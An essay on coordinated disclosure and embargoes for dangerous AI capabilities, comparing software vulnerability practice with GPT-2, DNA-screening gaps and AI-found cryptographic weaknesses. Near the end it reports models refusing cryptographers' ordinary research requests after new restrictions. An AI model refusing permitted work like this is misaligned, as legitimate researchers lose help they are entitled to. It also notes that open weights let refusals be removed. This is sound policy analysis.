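# Advance notice and embargoes before the release of AI capabilities

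## How software security handles advance notice and embargoes

An AI developer that finds a dangerous ability in a new model must decide whom to tell and when. It can release the model to everyone at once, give some people advance notice, or hold the model back. Advance notice often comes with an embargo, a period during which everyone who knows agrees to keep the information secret. Software companies, and the researchers who find flaws in their products, have faced much the same decision since the 1980s and have rules for it. Four specialists at the cable company Comcast, writing for Aspen Digital, have proposed modelling early access to powerful AI systems on those rules. Whether that would work depends on why the software rules succeed when they do.

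A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a weakness in a program or chip that lets someone do what its makers meant to prevent, such as reading another user's passwords. An exploit is code that uses the flaw to carry out an attack. The vendor, the company or volunteer project responsible for the product, fixes the flaw with a patch, which users must install. A flaw with no patch is a zero-day. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it and publishes it after an agreed period.

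### One flaw from discovery to patch adoption

On 10 August 2026 Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, reported to Oracle a flaw in VirtualBox, a program for running one operating system inside another. The dates that follow come from *Reporting Transparency*, the team's public table of its recent reports. Oracle had until 8 November to release a patch. It released one on 15 September, after 36 days, and the patch reached the first user's device the same day. Under the team's rules, the technical details were due out thirty days after the patch, on 15 October.

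As far as the finders knew, nobody else was aware of the flaw before 10 August. They could not rule out rediscovery, in which a second party independently finds the same flaw. An attacker who had found it would have had a zero-day that nobody was yet fixing.

Repair starts when the finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor. Project Zero sends the vendor a detailed technical description that includes the deadline. The vendor then checks the claim, judges how serious it is, and writes and tests a patch. A finder who gets no answer can turn to a coordinator. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes how staff try to verify the report, decide whether to take the case, contact the vendor, and plan to publish 45 days after they first try to contact the vendor. A week or two before publication,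 CERT/CC shows the vendor and the finder a draft of its public note.

Until the patch is released, an outside attacker knows little, provided nobody leaks. After that, anyone can compare the program before and after the update and see what the vendor changed. Google Project Zero (2019), in a set of answers last revised in July 2025, reports that attackers spend time on such comparisons and quickly establish the full details even when vendor and finder withhold them. With open-source software, whose code anyone can read, the team treats a public patch as usually equivalent to publishing the flaw, whether or not the programmer labels it as a security fix. So from 15 September, Oracle's users needed to update before attackers could exploit the flaw. Someone who updated that afternoon was safe from it, but a company that tests every update for three weeks was probably worse off than in August,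 because attackers now had the patch to study.

Publication gives the details to everyone, including defenders, who can then test whether the patch works and decide which machines to update first. The danger continues after publication. Manion (2018), CERT/CC's technical manager for vulnerability analysis, told a US Senate committee in *Written Testimony of Art Manion* that the process is complete only when updates are in wide use. The finder has almost no control over patch adoption, the share of affected systems on which users have installed the fix.

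### From open dispute to fixed dates

In the early years, no consistent rule governed how software flaws were disclosed. Some researchers published flaws immediately on mailing lists such as BugTraq, some vendors denied they existed, and companies often treated the researchers as attackers, as the Comcast specialists recount for Aspen Digital. CERT/CC opened in the late 1980s and gave people who found flaws somewhere to report them. Other emergency response teams followed, and together they founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams.

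That left the question of when to publish. Advocates of "full disclosure" argued that users should hear about a flaw immediately, because vendors ignored private reports and attackers might already know about it. The argument for secrecy was that publishing a flaw without a fix helps attackers exploit it. For more than a decade before Project Zero existed, Google's researchers let vendors choose the date. According to Google Project Zero, many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. A vendor without a deadline has little reason to hurry, because most of the harm from an attack falls on its customers.

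In October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) announced on BugTraq that it would publish the flaws it received 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch existed. Critics thought this far too slow. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Government Technology that withholding a flaw for 45 days "just plays into the hands of the bad guys", who did not need that long. He also conceded that CERT/CC could hardly have pleased both sides.

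The International Organization for Standardization later codified the practice in ISO/IEC 29147, its standard on vulnerability disclosure, and in a companion standard on how vendors handle reports internally. Organizations still differ somewhat on what "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" means. Project Zero uses the term only when the vendor picks the disclosure date, and calls its own practice a deadline policy. CERT/CC uses it in the broader and more common sense, for any private reporting and eventual publication.

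### The main deadlines and the reasons for them

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps the 45-day publication deadline set in 2000. CERT/CC considers this deadline tough enough for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter one would help. It also won't simply wait for a fix, because in its experience people who see no orderly publication coming often feel they have to publish on their own to pressure the vendor. CERT/CC publishes sooner if it has evidence of attacks, and later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. Before publication, it informs anyone it trusts who can contribute to the solution, and sometimes operators of critical infrastructure that it believes to be at risk.

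Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives vendors more time and separates the time for writing a patch from the time for installing it. The vendor has 90 days to release a patch. If it does, the team publishes the details of the vulnerability 30 days after the patch, so a patch on day 47 means publication on day 77. If it does not, the team publishes on day 90. A vendor that can release a patch by day 104 may ask for a grace period, and the team then publishes on day 120.

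Project Zero added the extra 30 days in 2021. Willis (2021), announcing the change, listed better patch adoption among the policy's goals, along with faster and more thorough patches. Updating a complex corporate network can take days or weeks (The Record, 2021). If attackers are already using a flaw against people, the deadline is 7 days instead of 90, with at most 3 days' grace. Secrecy in that case mainly keeps the victims uninformed. If the vendor releases a patch in time, users still get the 30 days to install it.

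Vendors mostly meet these limits. Between February 2015, when the grace period began, and July 2025, Google Project Zero counted 1,927 flaws subject to the deadline. Vendors patched 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period, which left 60 that the team published without a patch. The team also reports that one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years and that another released security updates twice as regularly. These are the team's own figures, with no comparison group. The team acknowledges that some vendors have prioritized its reports over others that carried no deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying fixes for other people's reports.

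Project Zero argues that publishing the 60 flaws helped attackers little, because a single flaw is usually only one part of an attack, and an attacker skilled enough to build the rest could have found another way in. The argument is plausible, but it holds only as long as the rest of the attack is hard to build.

Apart from the 7 days for flaws already under attack, the shortest of these limits is for Linux distributions, which package the system and ship its updates to most of its users. Distributors learn of some flaws early on a private mailing list. Under the rules in Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, an embargo on that list may last at most 14 days, and preferably fewer than 7. Anyone reporting a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the system, must first go to the kernel's own security team and wait for a fix, so the distributors need time only to build,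 test and package it.

Openwall, the project that runs the list, requires a distribution to have a record of releasing fixes within 10 days of publication before it can join. Openwall reasons that users of a slower distribution would not benefit from a week's warning. Members may share the details only with colleagues who need them for the repair. They may not give customers the fix early, even without explaining it, and a member that leaks must report the leak urgently and investigate. Embargoes vary in length within the limit and occasionally run slightly over it. Openwall recorded 11.7 days for an OpenStack flaw in February 2026 and slightly over 14 for a group of flaws in AppArmor, a Linux security component. The embargo on a Git fix in January 2025 lasted about 5 days for Openwall's members.

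Embargoes are hard to coordinate when groups start counting from different points. The kernel team's occasional embargoes run from the day a fix exists, while those on the distributors' list run from the first message. In 2026, Alexander quoted researchers at the security firm Qualys on the public oss-security list, who had given up on reconciling the policies and would coordinate kernel flaws only with the kernel team. Distributors may then learn of a serious flaw no earlier than everyone else.

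All of these numbers are judgements from experience, though economists have built models of the best deadline.

### Announcing a flaw without describing it

When the maker of a chip or shared component fixes a flaw, users don't benefit until phone makers and others build the fix into their own products. Willis (2025) called this delay the "upstream patch gap", and in July 2025 Project Zero began a trial to shrink it. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team now publishes the names of the vendor and product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires. It withholds technical details, demonstration code and anything else it thinks would materially help someone find the flaw.

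Project Zero hopes that a phone maker will see the notice of a report against its chip supplier and start asking about the fix. By default, it declines requests to share the report itself privately with phone makers. It has seen sharing under embargo lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent choices about whom to include. A bare notice goes to everyone, so Project Zero doesn't have to choose who receives it.

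Willis thinks the notice doesn't help attackers, since everybody already assumes that complex software contains flaws. That is surely right for a product the size of Windows, but it is less clear for a small project. A commenter in *Policy and Disclosure* (2025), a Hacker News thread, pointed out that a stable open-source project may make fewer than ten changes in 90 days that could affect security. Attackers who know that a fix is coming could pick it out as soon as it appears and start work before downstream users have it.

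After more than a year, there is too little evidence to tell whether the trial has achieved its main aim of narrowing the gap. The team's public table, updated on 3 November 2026, listed 57 reports from that year as closed. The team knew when the first user's device had received the fix in only 11 of those cases, and entered "Unknown" for the other 46. Six more reports had passed their deadline without a fix, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

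### Meltdown and Spectre

These procedures work best when there is one finder and one vendor. Manion told the Senate that such cases were largely solved, but that cases with many vendors were unsolved. The hearing was about the best-known case involving many vendors.

Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in the design of processors. To save time, a modern processor guesses which instructions will come next and carries them out in advance. This leaves traces in the cache, a small area of fast memory, and a malicious program can use those traces to infer passwords or encryption keys in memory it isn't allowed to read. Updates to operating systems and to the processors' built-in code could reduce the risk, but most of the flaws could be fixed fully only with new hardware.

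Project Zero informed the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017. Its usual 90-day deadline would have expired by September, but after consulting the companies it extended the embargo to 9 January 2018. It eventually published after 216 days, the longest of the ten deadline exceptions it lists.

Intel (2018) told Congress in a letter that knowledge of the flaws spread in stages, first to a core group that developed the fixes, then to computer makers and cloud providers, who received only what they needed to test and install them. Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Google all had advance notice. SecurityWeek reported that none of the companies had told US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, or CERT/CC. Both learned of the flaws from the public announcement, although Intel cited CERT/CC's own guide to disclosure among the practices it had followed. Packet Storm's *Lawmakers Not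 Happy Chip Flaws Were Kept From Industry* quotes a letter in which members of Congress complained about the number of firms "caught off guard".

Intel defended its decision by saying that it had seen no sign of attacks, and that telling infrastructure operators would have raised the risk of a leak without producing a fix any sooner. It had planned to brief governments shortly before 9 January. Google left the vendors to decide whom else to tell, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry*, and AMD told nobody. Splitting the decision among the companies probably helps explain why none of them took responsibility for checking who had been left out.

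Work on the embargoed fix for Meltdown helped prompt other researchers to rediscover the flaw. Linux developers work in public, so anyone could watch them repair it. By the middle of 2017, a group at Graz University of Technology had already published KAISER, a Linux patch for a lesser weakness that also helped against Meltdown (Taipei Times, 2018). That autumn, the Graz researchers noticed a surge of programming around their patch and began to seriously consider that there might be a deeper flaw, according to the Daily Herald. They had a working exploit on 3 December and wrote to Intel at once. When they first spoke to someone there nine days later, they were surprised to hear that the company already knew, according to The Verge's *Keeping Spectre Secret* (2018).

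Others were reading the same patches. On 20 December, Corbet (2017) reported in *The current state of kernel page-table isolation*, on the Linux news site LWN, that the work was nearing its final form after only a couple of months. On 1 January, the anonymous blog python sweetness inferred in *The mysterious case of the Linux Page Table Isolation patches* (2018) that apparently all modern processors had an embargoed flaw, partly because similar changes had begun to appear in Windows. Willison (2018), in *How the industry-breaking Spectre bug stayed secret for seven months*, later quoted an observer who saw "a security patch being readied under pressure from a deadline". The Register brought the story to a wide audience on 2 January with *'Kernel memory leaking' Intel processor design flaw forces Linux, Windows redesign* (2018). The next day, the companies went public six days early, and a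 doctoral student in Amsterdam posted evidence of a working exploit, according to an update to The Register's report.

An industry specialist told All About Circuits that many engineers were still testing their patches when the news broke. Some of the updates caused new problems. Intel's updates made machines unstable, one for Windows 7 let any user read the memory it was supposed to protect, and some computers with AMD chips would not start. Manion attributed these problems partly to lack of lead time and partly to the complexity of the work, and there is no good way to separate the two causes.

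Manion's overall verdict was fairly favourable. Competitors had cooperated, and large service providers had protected many users at once. But he thought the companies had put too much weight on preventing a leak. He would have them notify the original makers first, then the firms that build on their products, and in rare cases major service providers and infrastructure operators as well. Because each additional party makes a leak more likely, he argued that embargoes should be shorter when more parties are told. Manion spoke for an organisation that had been left out, which is a reason to discount his view somewhat. But he reported only a few leaks by organisations that CERT/CC had notified, over 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, and the clues in 2017 came from organisations that had been included in the embargo.

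### When an embargo protects people

An embargo protects people when attackers do not already know of the flaw, someone can produce a fix in time, and users install the fix before attackers work out the flaw.

Nobody can check the first condition directly. Finders mostly infer it from the absence of known attacks, as Intel did, but this is weak evidence because careful attackers try to leave no trace. The condition also becomes less likely to hold over time, since each further month gives someone else a chance to find the same flaw. Coopersmith (2026) noted in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that some open-source maintainers now doubt it holds at all for flaws found with AI.

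A timely fix depends on the vendor's willingness as well as on engineering. If a vendor tells Project Zero that it will not issue a patch, the team makes its report public immediately. Partial fixes are harder to judge. The software updates for Spectre were worth waiting for even though they did not fully fix it, but an embargo that lasted until people had replaced their processors would have been intolerably long.

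Users differ most in how quickly they can install updates. A cloud provider can update its machines centrally and protect thousands of customers who never hear of the flaw. Operators of safety-critical systems such as power stations need more time, and Manion advised them against installing the Meltdown and Spectre updates without significant testing first. They still had that testing to do when the embargo ended for everyone on 3 January.

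## Deciding whether a delay would help

A software embargo gives a vendor time to write a patch. An AI developer that copies the practice should know what the delay would give people time to do. If a new model has found bugs in ordinary programs, the vendors can fix them, and the software rules apply almost unchanged. If the model can write persuasive fake news, nobody can issue a patch, and a delay may only postpone the harm.

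### From a flaw to a capability

A dangerous capability does harm through a weakness outside the model, whereas a software flaw is a mistake in a particular product. For example, a model that imitates voices threatens a company's accounts department because the staff there treat a familiar voice as proof of identity. The developer controls the model but not how accounts departments check who is calling.

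The comparison with software disclosure makes most sense if the weakness outside the model counts as the flaw and the model as something like the exploit. The other parts of software disclosure then have rough equivalents.

| Software disclosure | Nearest equivalent for an AI capability | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw | The weakness that the capability exploits, such as a bug, a gap in a screening system or a social habit | It may lie outside any product |
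| The exploit | The model | The developer sells it, and it has many harmless uses |
| The vendor | Whoever can change the exposed system | This may be nobody, or millions of organisations |
| The patch | A software fix, a better filter, a new technical standard or a change of procedure | It is often partial |
| The moment of repair | The date by which enough exposed systems have changed | There may never be such a date |

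The developer's own position has no close match in software. Holding back a model deprives people of a useful product, whereas a Project Zero researcher who keeps a flaw secret for 90 days does not. Those people may include defenders, since many of these abilities are dual-use. A model that finds bugs for criminals can also find them for maintainers, which is why Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives defenders early access.

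Sometimes the developer can do the repair itself, by training the model to refuse dangerous requests or by blocking them with a filter. It can then finish the work before general release without warning anyone. This protects people only as well as the safeguard works, and only while the developer runs the model on its own machines. If the weights are open, meaning anyone can download the model's parameters, users can usually remove the refusals, so the repair has to happen in the outside world.

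### Four things a developer can withhold

Anyone who reads a software vulnerability report learns that the flaw exists, where it is and usually how to exploit it. An AI developer can release four things separately: the fact that a capability exists, the method behind it, access to the model, and the specific weaknesses the model has found.

Announcing that a capability exists lets people prepare and gives an attacker little to work with directly. Project Zero applies the same idea when it publishes notices that name a product and a deadline but don't describe the flaw. However, a rival laboratory or a foreign intelligence service also learns from the announcement that the goal is within reach and worth funding.

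The method matters mainly to people who could build a system of their own. For everyone else, access matters most, and it is the only one of the four that a developer can grant in degrees and later withdraw, though not once the weights are public. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, planned to offer a hosted version for a while before releasing the weights, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that someone leaked them 12 days in.

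Developers call this kind of gradual opening a staged release, a term that has become vaguer over time. In 2019, according to the forum post *Staged release*, it meant publishing a weaker model's weights before a stronger one's. For models that customers reach only through the developer's servers, it can also mean starting with few users or leaving out functions such as fine-tuning (training the model further on a customer's own data). The post casts doubt on whether any of this achieves much when each new model is only slightly better than those already on sale, but it makes exceptions for a time when a small advance could enable catastrophic misuse and for developers that are bad at testing their models before release.

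A list of the specific weaknesses a model has found is the closest thing to an ordinary vulnerability report, and the reasons for keeping it private are the same. But keeping the list private does little if any customer can use the model to find the same weaknesses. A developer that withholds the list while selling access to the model also has to block customers from using it that way.

### Why publication may help defenders less

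In software, the case for eventually publishing vulnerabilities is strong enough that people argue mostly about when to do it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether AI researchers could draw the same conclusion about their own work. They considered only whether publishing research that people could misuse leads to more misuse or less. They left out the other benefits of open science, which they said might outweigh a loss of security.

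Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it anyway. It therefore most helps those who can apply a result but could not discover it themselves, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Where that range lies depends on what the researchers release. A scientific insight is most useful to skilled groups that had nearly reached it themselves. Code helps people who could not have written it from the paper, and trained weights help those who could not afford the computing to train them.

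Defenders may already know about the problem too. If they don't, a warning can get more people working on it. Shevlane and Dafoe then ask whether an effective solution exists and how hard it is to spread, and most of their argument depends on these two points.

A programmer can often patch a software flaw within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret protects users less.

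In some other fields, defenders can do little with advance notice. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He acknowledged that there was no simple and complete remedy short of giving up master keys, which would have meant replacing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is the extreme case, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbours defend against one.

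Shevlane and Dafoe argued that much of AI is more like locks than software in this respect. AI systems often do things that people previously had to do, so their misuse tends to exploit social arrangements. Their example was a real fraud in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. Recognising people by their voices is useful, and no software update can stop people doing it. Automatic detection is of limited help, because someone would have to monitor calls, pay for the computing and deal with false alarms about real callers. Attackers can also adapt to detectors. Researchers at the University of Washington used a detector to filter articles from Grover, their fake-news generator. The articles that got through were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector had many of the new articles to learn from.

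Their conclusion was tentative: publication would harm security in a significant fraction of cases in AI, and more often than in computer security.

If somebody else is likely to publish the same thing soon, Shevlane and Dafoe would not count that as a reason to publish. They told researchers to ask instead which decision they would want the whole field to make. That seems right as a rule for publication norms, since otherwise each laboratory could use the others as an excuse. It is less help to a developer planning a delay. If a rival is going to release a similar model in six weeks, a delay gives defenders at most six weeks to prepare.

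The argument is also out of date in one respect. In 2020 the systems that caused concern produced text, voices and video. Models now find flaws in programs and in mathematics, some of which can be fixed completely. "AI" is too broad a category for a single verdict, and Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledged that different strands of research might need different treatment. Their questions about solutions are more useful when a developer asks them about one weakness at a time.

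The lack of a fix is a reason to withhold a capability, but not obviously a reason to delay its release. If no defence is coming, the danger will be much the same after the delay as before it. The developer may still want time to study the danger or to let people get used to it. These were roughly OpenAI's reasons in 2019.

### GPT-2, which had no patch

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a program that continues a piece of text in a plausible way. OpenAI at first published only the smallest of four versions, measured by the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. It feared that people would use the larger versions to produce fake news, impersonate others in email, or fill social media with automated abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives OpenAI's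 account of what followed.

| Month in 2019 | Version released | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The announcement of GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | A set of sample outputs from all four versions, for training detectors |
| August | 774 million | The first version of OpenAI's report |
| November | 1.5 billion | The updated report and a detector |

OpenAI wanted to study the risks and benefits of each version before releasing a larger one, and to give other people time to react. Researchers could work on countermeasures, and the public could get used to trusting what it read a little less. To help with the research, OpenAI gave four universities and institutes early access to the larger versions. Each had to negotiate its own legal agreement, a process OpenAI found slow.

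OpenAI also monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. Staff found people discussing misuse of GPT-2 but no direct misuse, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. These people seemed to know little about machine learning, and OpenAI attributed their interest to press coverage of its announcement. By November, some people were discussing using GPT-2 for spam and phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away passwords), but there was no sign that anyone was writing the code to do so.

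This was reasonable evidence about amateurs but poor evidence about states and organised criminals, who do not plan on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this, and they knew that several governments had experimented with the model. The lack of misuse also doesn't show that the delay prevented any. GPT-2 may not have been much use to spammers, because it still needed a good deal of human supervision to produce convincing messages in bulk.

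The main technical product of the nine months was the detector, which recognised text from the largest version with about 95% accuracy in tests where half the samples came from GPT-2 and half from web pages that people had written. Even at that accuracy, most of a website's alarms could be false. Suppose a website checks a million posts, of which 1% come from the model, and the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts and wrongly flags 49,500 of the 990,000 others, so about five out of every six alarms are false. An attacker could also make detection harder by training the model further. When researchers did this to GPT-2 with Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of OpenAI's earlier, simpler detectors fell to 76%. OpenAI expected websites to keep relying mainly on other signals, such as how many accounts share one internet address.

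Experiments at Cornell University suggest that the last stage of the delay withheld little, because by August propagandists could already download a version nearly as persuasive as the largest one. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain picked the most readable fake news articles from each version and asked people to judge their credibility. Readers found the articles from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time, compared with about 75% for both larger versions, which was similar to real articles from *The New York Times*. A follow-up without the hand-picking again found a smaller gap between the two largest versions than between the middle two.

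Outsiders had meanwhile rebuilt GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, made a replica and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, published theirs before OpenAI released its largest version, partly to prove that anyone reasonably competent could. OpenAI had already described how GPT-2 worked, so it was withholding only access, one of the four things it could have withheld. It also had little idea how long this would delay others. Before the first announcement, it didn't know how soon other laboratories would have similar systems, and later it mostly couldn't find out how far the replication attempts had got.

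Critics drew heavily on computer security. In an interview with Shevlane and Dafoe, Gokaslan contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with the usual delay of about one month for software flaws. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first objected that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he said that they were dangerous and that researchers therefore needed access to them to build defences. Grover's creators argued that malicious actors could easily make their own generator and that defenders needed one to study.

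Gokaslan's replica was a stronger argument than his comparison with software flaws. A month is often long enough to patch a software flaw, but the comparison doesn't apply to a danger that has no patch. The replica showed that students could undo the delay. A delay could still hinder the many wrongdoers who lack the skill or computing power to make their own copy, as Shevlane and Dafoe argued about text generators in general, but only until a capable person puts a copy online for everyone.

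On balance, the nine months were useful for research but gave the public little protection. A shorter delay would probably have achieved about as much, though OpenAI could not easily have known that in February.

### Screening DNA orders, where a patch took months

Laboratories buy custom DNA from companies that make it. Many of these companies use software to check each order for genetic sequences that encode toxins or parts of dangerous viruses. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., *Science*, 2025) found that the software could miss DNA that encodes harmful proteins redesigned by AI tools. Bruce Wittmann and several of his colleagues on the paper worked at Microsoft.

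The team used a computer to generate more than 70,000 variants of known proteins of concern and tested whether four screening tools could detect them. Detection varied widely, and the weakest tool missed most of the variants. The researchers then privately told the tools' makers, DNA manufacturers and government authorities about the problem, following the example of software emergency response teams. The public learned of it when the team published its work in October 2025, about two years after starting.

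During that time the toolmakers wrote and distributed updates. The updated tools caught, on average, about 97% of the variants that the researchers judged most likely to keep their harmful function, and a smaller share of those that looked less likely to work. The team made none of these proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed ones would be dangerous. The updates also don't help when a manufacturer does not screen its orders.

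Even so, the delay had a clear purpose, since a handful of toolmakers could write the repair and each could pass it on to many manufacturers. Shevlane and Dafoe count this kind of centralisation in favour of disclosing to defenders. But the team could not withhold access to the capability, because the design tools it had used were already open to anyone. Someone else might have run the same test at any point in those two years, so the team had reason to hurry and could not rely on silence as a lasting solution.

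The paper gives the problem and the results but leaves out the sensitive data and code, which the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation, holds. The organisation sorts this material into tiers by hazard and checks who is asking, and why, before it releases any. This keeps details of the particular weaknesses under control for as long as the 3% matters.

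### Weaknesses in encryption, where repair may take years

Encryption that protects websites and bank transfers relies on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without a key. The two most widely used systems of this kind are RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. A large enough quantum computer could break both, so the US standards agency NIST has chosen replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. It published the first of these standards in 2024, and governments have set deadlines for switching that run to 2035 (Parekh, 2026, *AI’s Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption’s Door*). When AI began to find weaknesses in the old systems, the replacements had been available for two years but had not been widely adopted.

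Some of the year's findings needed no delay. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum digital signature, and another on a shortened version of AES, the most common cipher for bulk data. Neither attack affected a system in use, so no one needed time to fix one before publication. Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought the timing could hardly be better, since the world was still choosing among new algorithms and could drop the weak ones.

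In November Anthropic had results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum standards. This time it showed them privately to several cryptographers before publishing on 30 November. A newly formed panel of specialists, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, released its assessment the same day. It found no practical break, because the proposed attack would need more computation than attacks already known. The delay gave the experts time to work out what the result meant, which is a sensible use of a few weeks, but it did not stop the rumours. Knodel (2026) recounts in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that *Nature* ran a speculative story on 26 November, and that people took the appearance of the panel's website, which listed eminent names and promised a statement, as a sign of catastrophe.

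The serious findings were different ones and are still not public. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been in private talks with the US government since the summer. According to the article, they told the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects government communications, that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

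On 2 December the NSA publicly urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography. The next day, according to Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, *The New York Times* reported that the agency had privately asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency.

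Accounts conflict over whether the laboratories then paused. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them had. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused, and that the agency was considering rules for future work, including security clearances and a "first look" at findings. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* says other possible rules would limit what commercial users can do. On 8 December the agency disputed the reports of a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

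Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave their own account on 5 December in a joint statement, which announced no pause. They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had promptly reported them to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They also planned to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027; they had previously expected this to take several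 years.

The companies disclosed that the attack exists but withheld the other three things they could have kept secret. A normal software embargo usually hides the flaw's existence too. A few engineers at Oracle could repair VirtualBox without anyone else knowing, but every organisation that uses RSA has to find where it uses it and replace it in its own systems. Most will not begin such an expensive job without a public reason, though they do not need to see the attack to do it. Years of secrecy would also have done more damage, because anyone can record encrypted messages today and read them later, and the new algorithms protect only what people encrypt with them.

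It is harder to judge whether the fact should have come out sooner. If the talks did begin in the summer, other organisations lost some months of preparation, but the government may have needed part of that time to check the findings. Outsiders cannot tell how long the delay was or whether it was reasonable, because the companies have not published the dates.

The companies and the government also did not say which algorithms the findings affect. Soghoian (2026) argued in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that this left people to work from scattered hints. Cloudflare's chief executive advised them to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms singled out in the NSA's guidance that there was an attack on common elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier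 said he had heard something similar from a reliable source. As with Meltdown, the precautions gave clues to the secret. Soghoian's main fear was a rushed migration, which would cost more than a planned one and could take important systems down.

He has a point about naming the algorithms. An organisation that knew which one was weakest could replace it first. Naming it would also tell attackers where to search, but if Valsorda is right, they can probably guess, and secrecy then mostly hurts defenders who don't follow cryptography closely enough to guess too.

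Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepted that people sometimes need time to assess a discovery and respond before it becomes public (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She supported coordination between the laboratories, security agencies and academic cryptographers, but opposed slowing the research. People trust a cryptographic system because many experts have tried to break it and failed, and she saw no reason to assume that mathematical discoveries would stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in the field, though her argument does not depend on it.

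The main argument for a pause is the risk of theft. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. A pause protects against this because nobody can steal a result that doesn't exist yet, whereas secrecy depends on the laboratories' own security. But a pause only helps if nobody else reaches the same result in the meantime, and while it lasts the defenders don't learn how much time they have left. Anthropic and OpenAI made a related point when they defended testing their models' code-breaking skills before release, arguing that a developer that stops looking may end up selling a capability it doesn't know about.

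Restrictions on customers also have drawbacks. Grubbs (2026), an academic cryptographer, reported in his protest *Un cri de cœur chiffré* that models had begun to refuse colleagues' ordinary research requests, including some that the same models would readily have helped with a few weeks earlier. He accepted that the safety concerns were legitimate, but feared that the restrictions could stifle independent research in cryptography. Many of the researchers he was speaking for test the new standards on which the whole repair depends.

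For now, Goldwasser's line seems the better policy.

### Four questions for a developer

A developer can settle most of this with four questions about the weakness that its model exposes.

1. Is there a defence? A partial one counts, as the DNA screening updates did. If there is none, even in prospect, a delay only postpones the harm, and the real choice lies between a lasting restriction and release.
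2. Who can build it? If it is a few identifiable organisations, the developer can tell them privately. If every user has to act, the developer has to make at least the fact public.
3. How long does it take? The answer should include the time people need to install the defence. It is of little use unless the developer also estimates how soon someone else will have the same capability.
4. Would notice speed it up? A warning does nothing for people who already know of the danger, or who are waiting for something that the warning cannot supply.

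The developer should ask the last question separately about the fact that the capability exists, the method, access to the model and the particular findings, because the answers can differ. For example, early access to a model may help a bank test its defences even when a description of it would not.

Suppose a model can copy anyone's voice from a few seconds of audio. Banks that accept a customer's voice as a password could ask for something else instead, but they might need several months to switch. Private notice would prompt them to start. Families could agree on a code word to guard against calls that imitate a relative, but most never will, however long the developer waits. A delay of some months would be worthwhile for the banks, but the developer should not extend it in the hope that everyone else will catch up.

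## Choosing whom to notify and what access to give them

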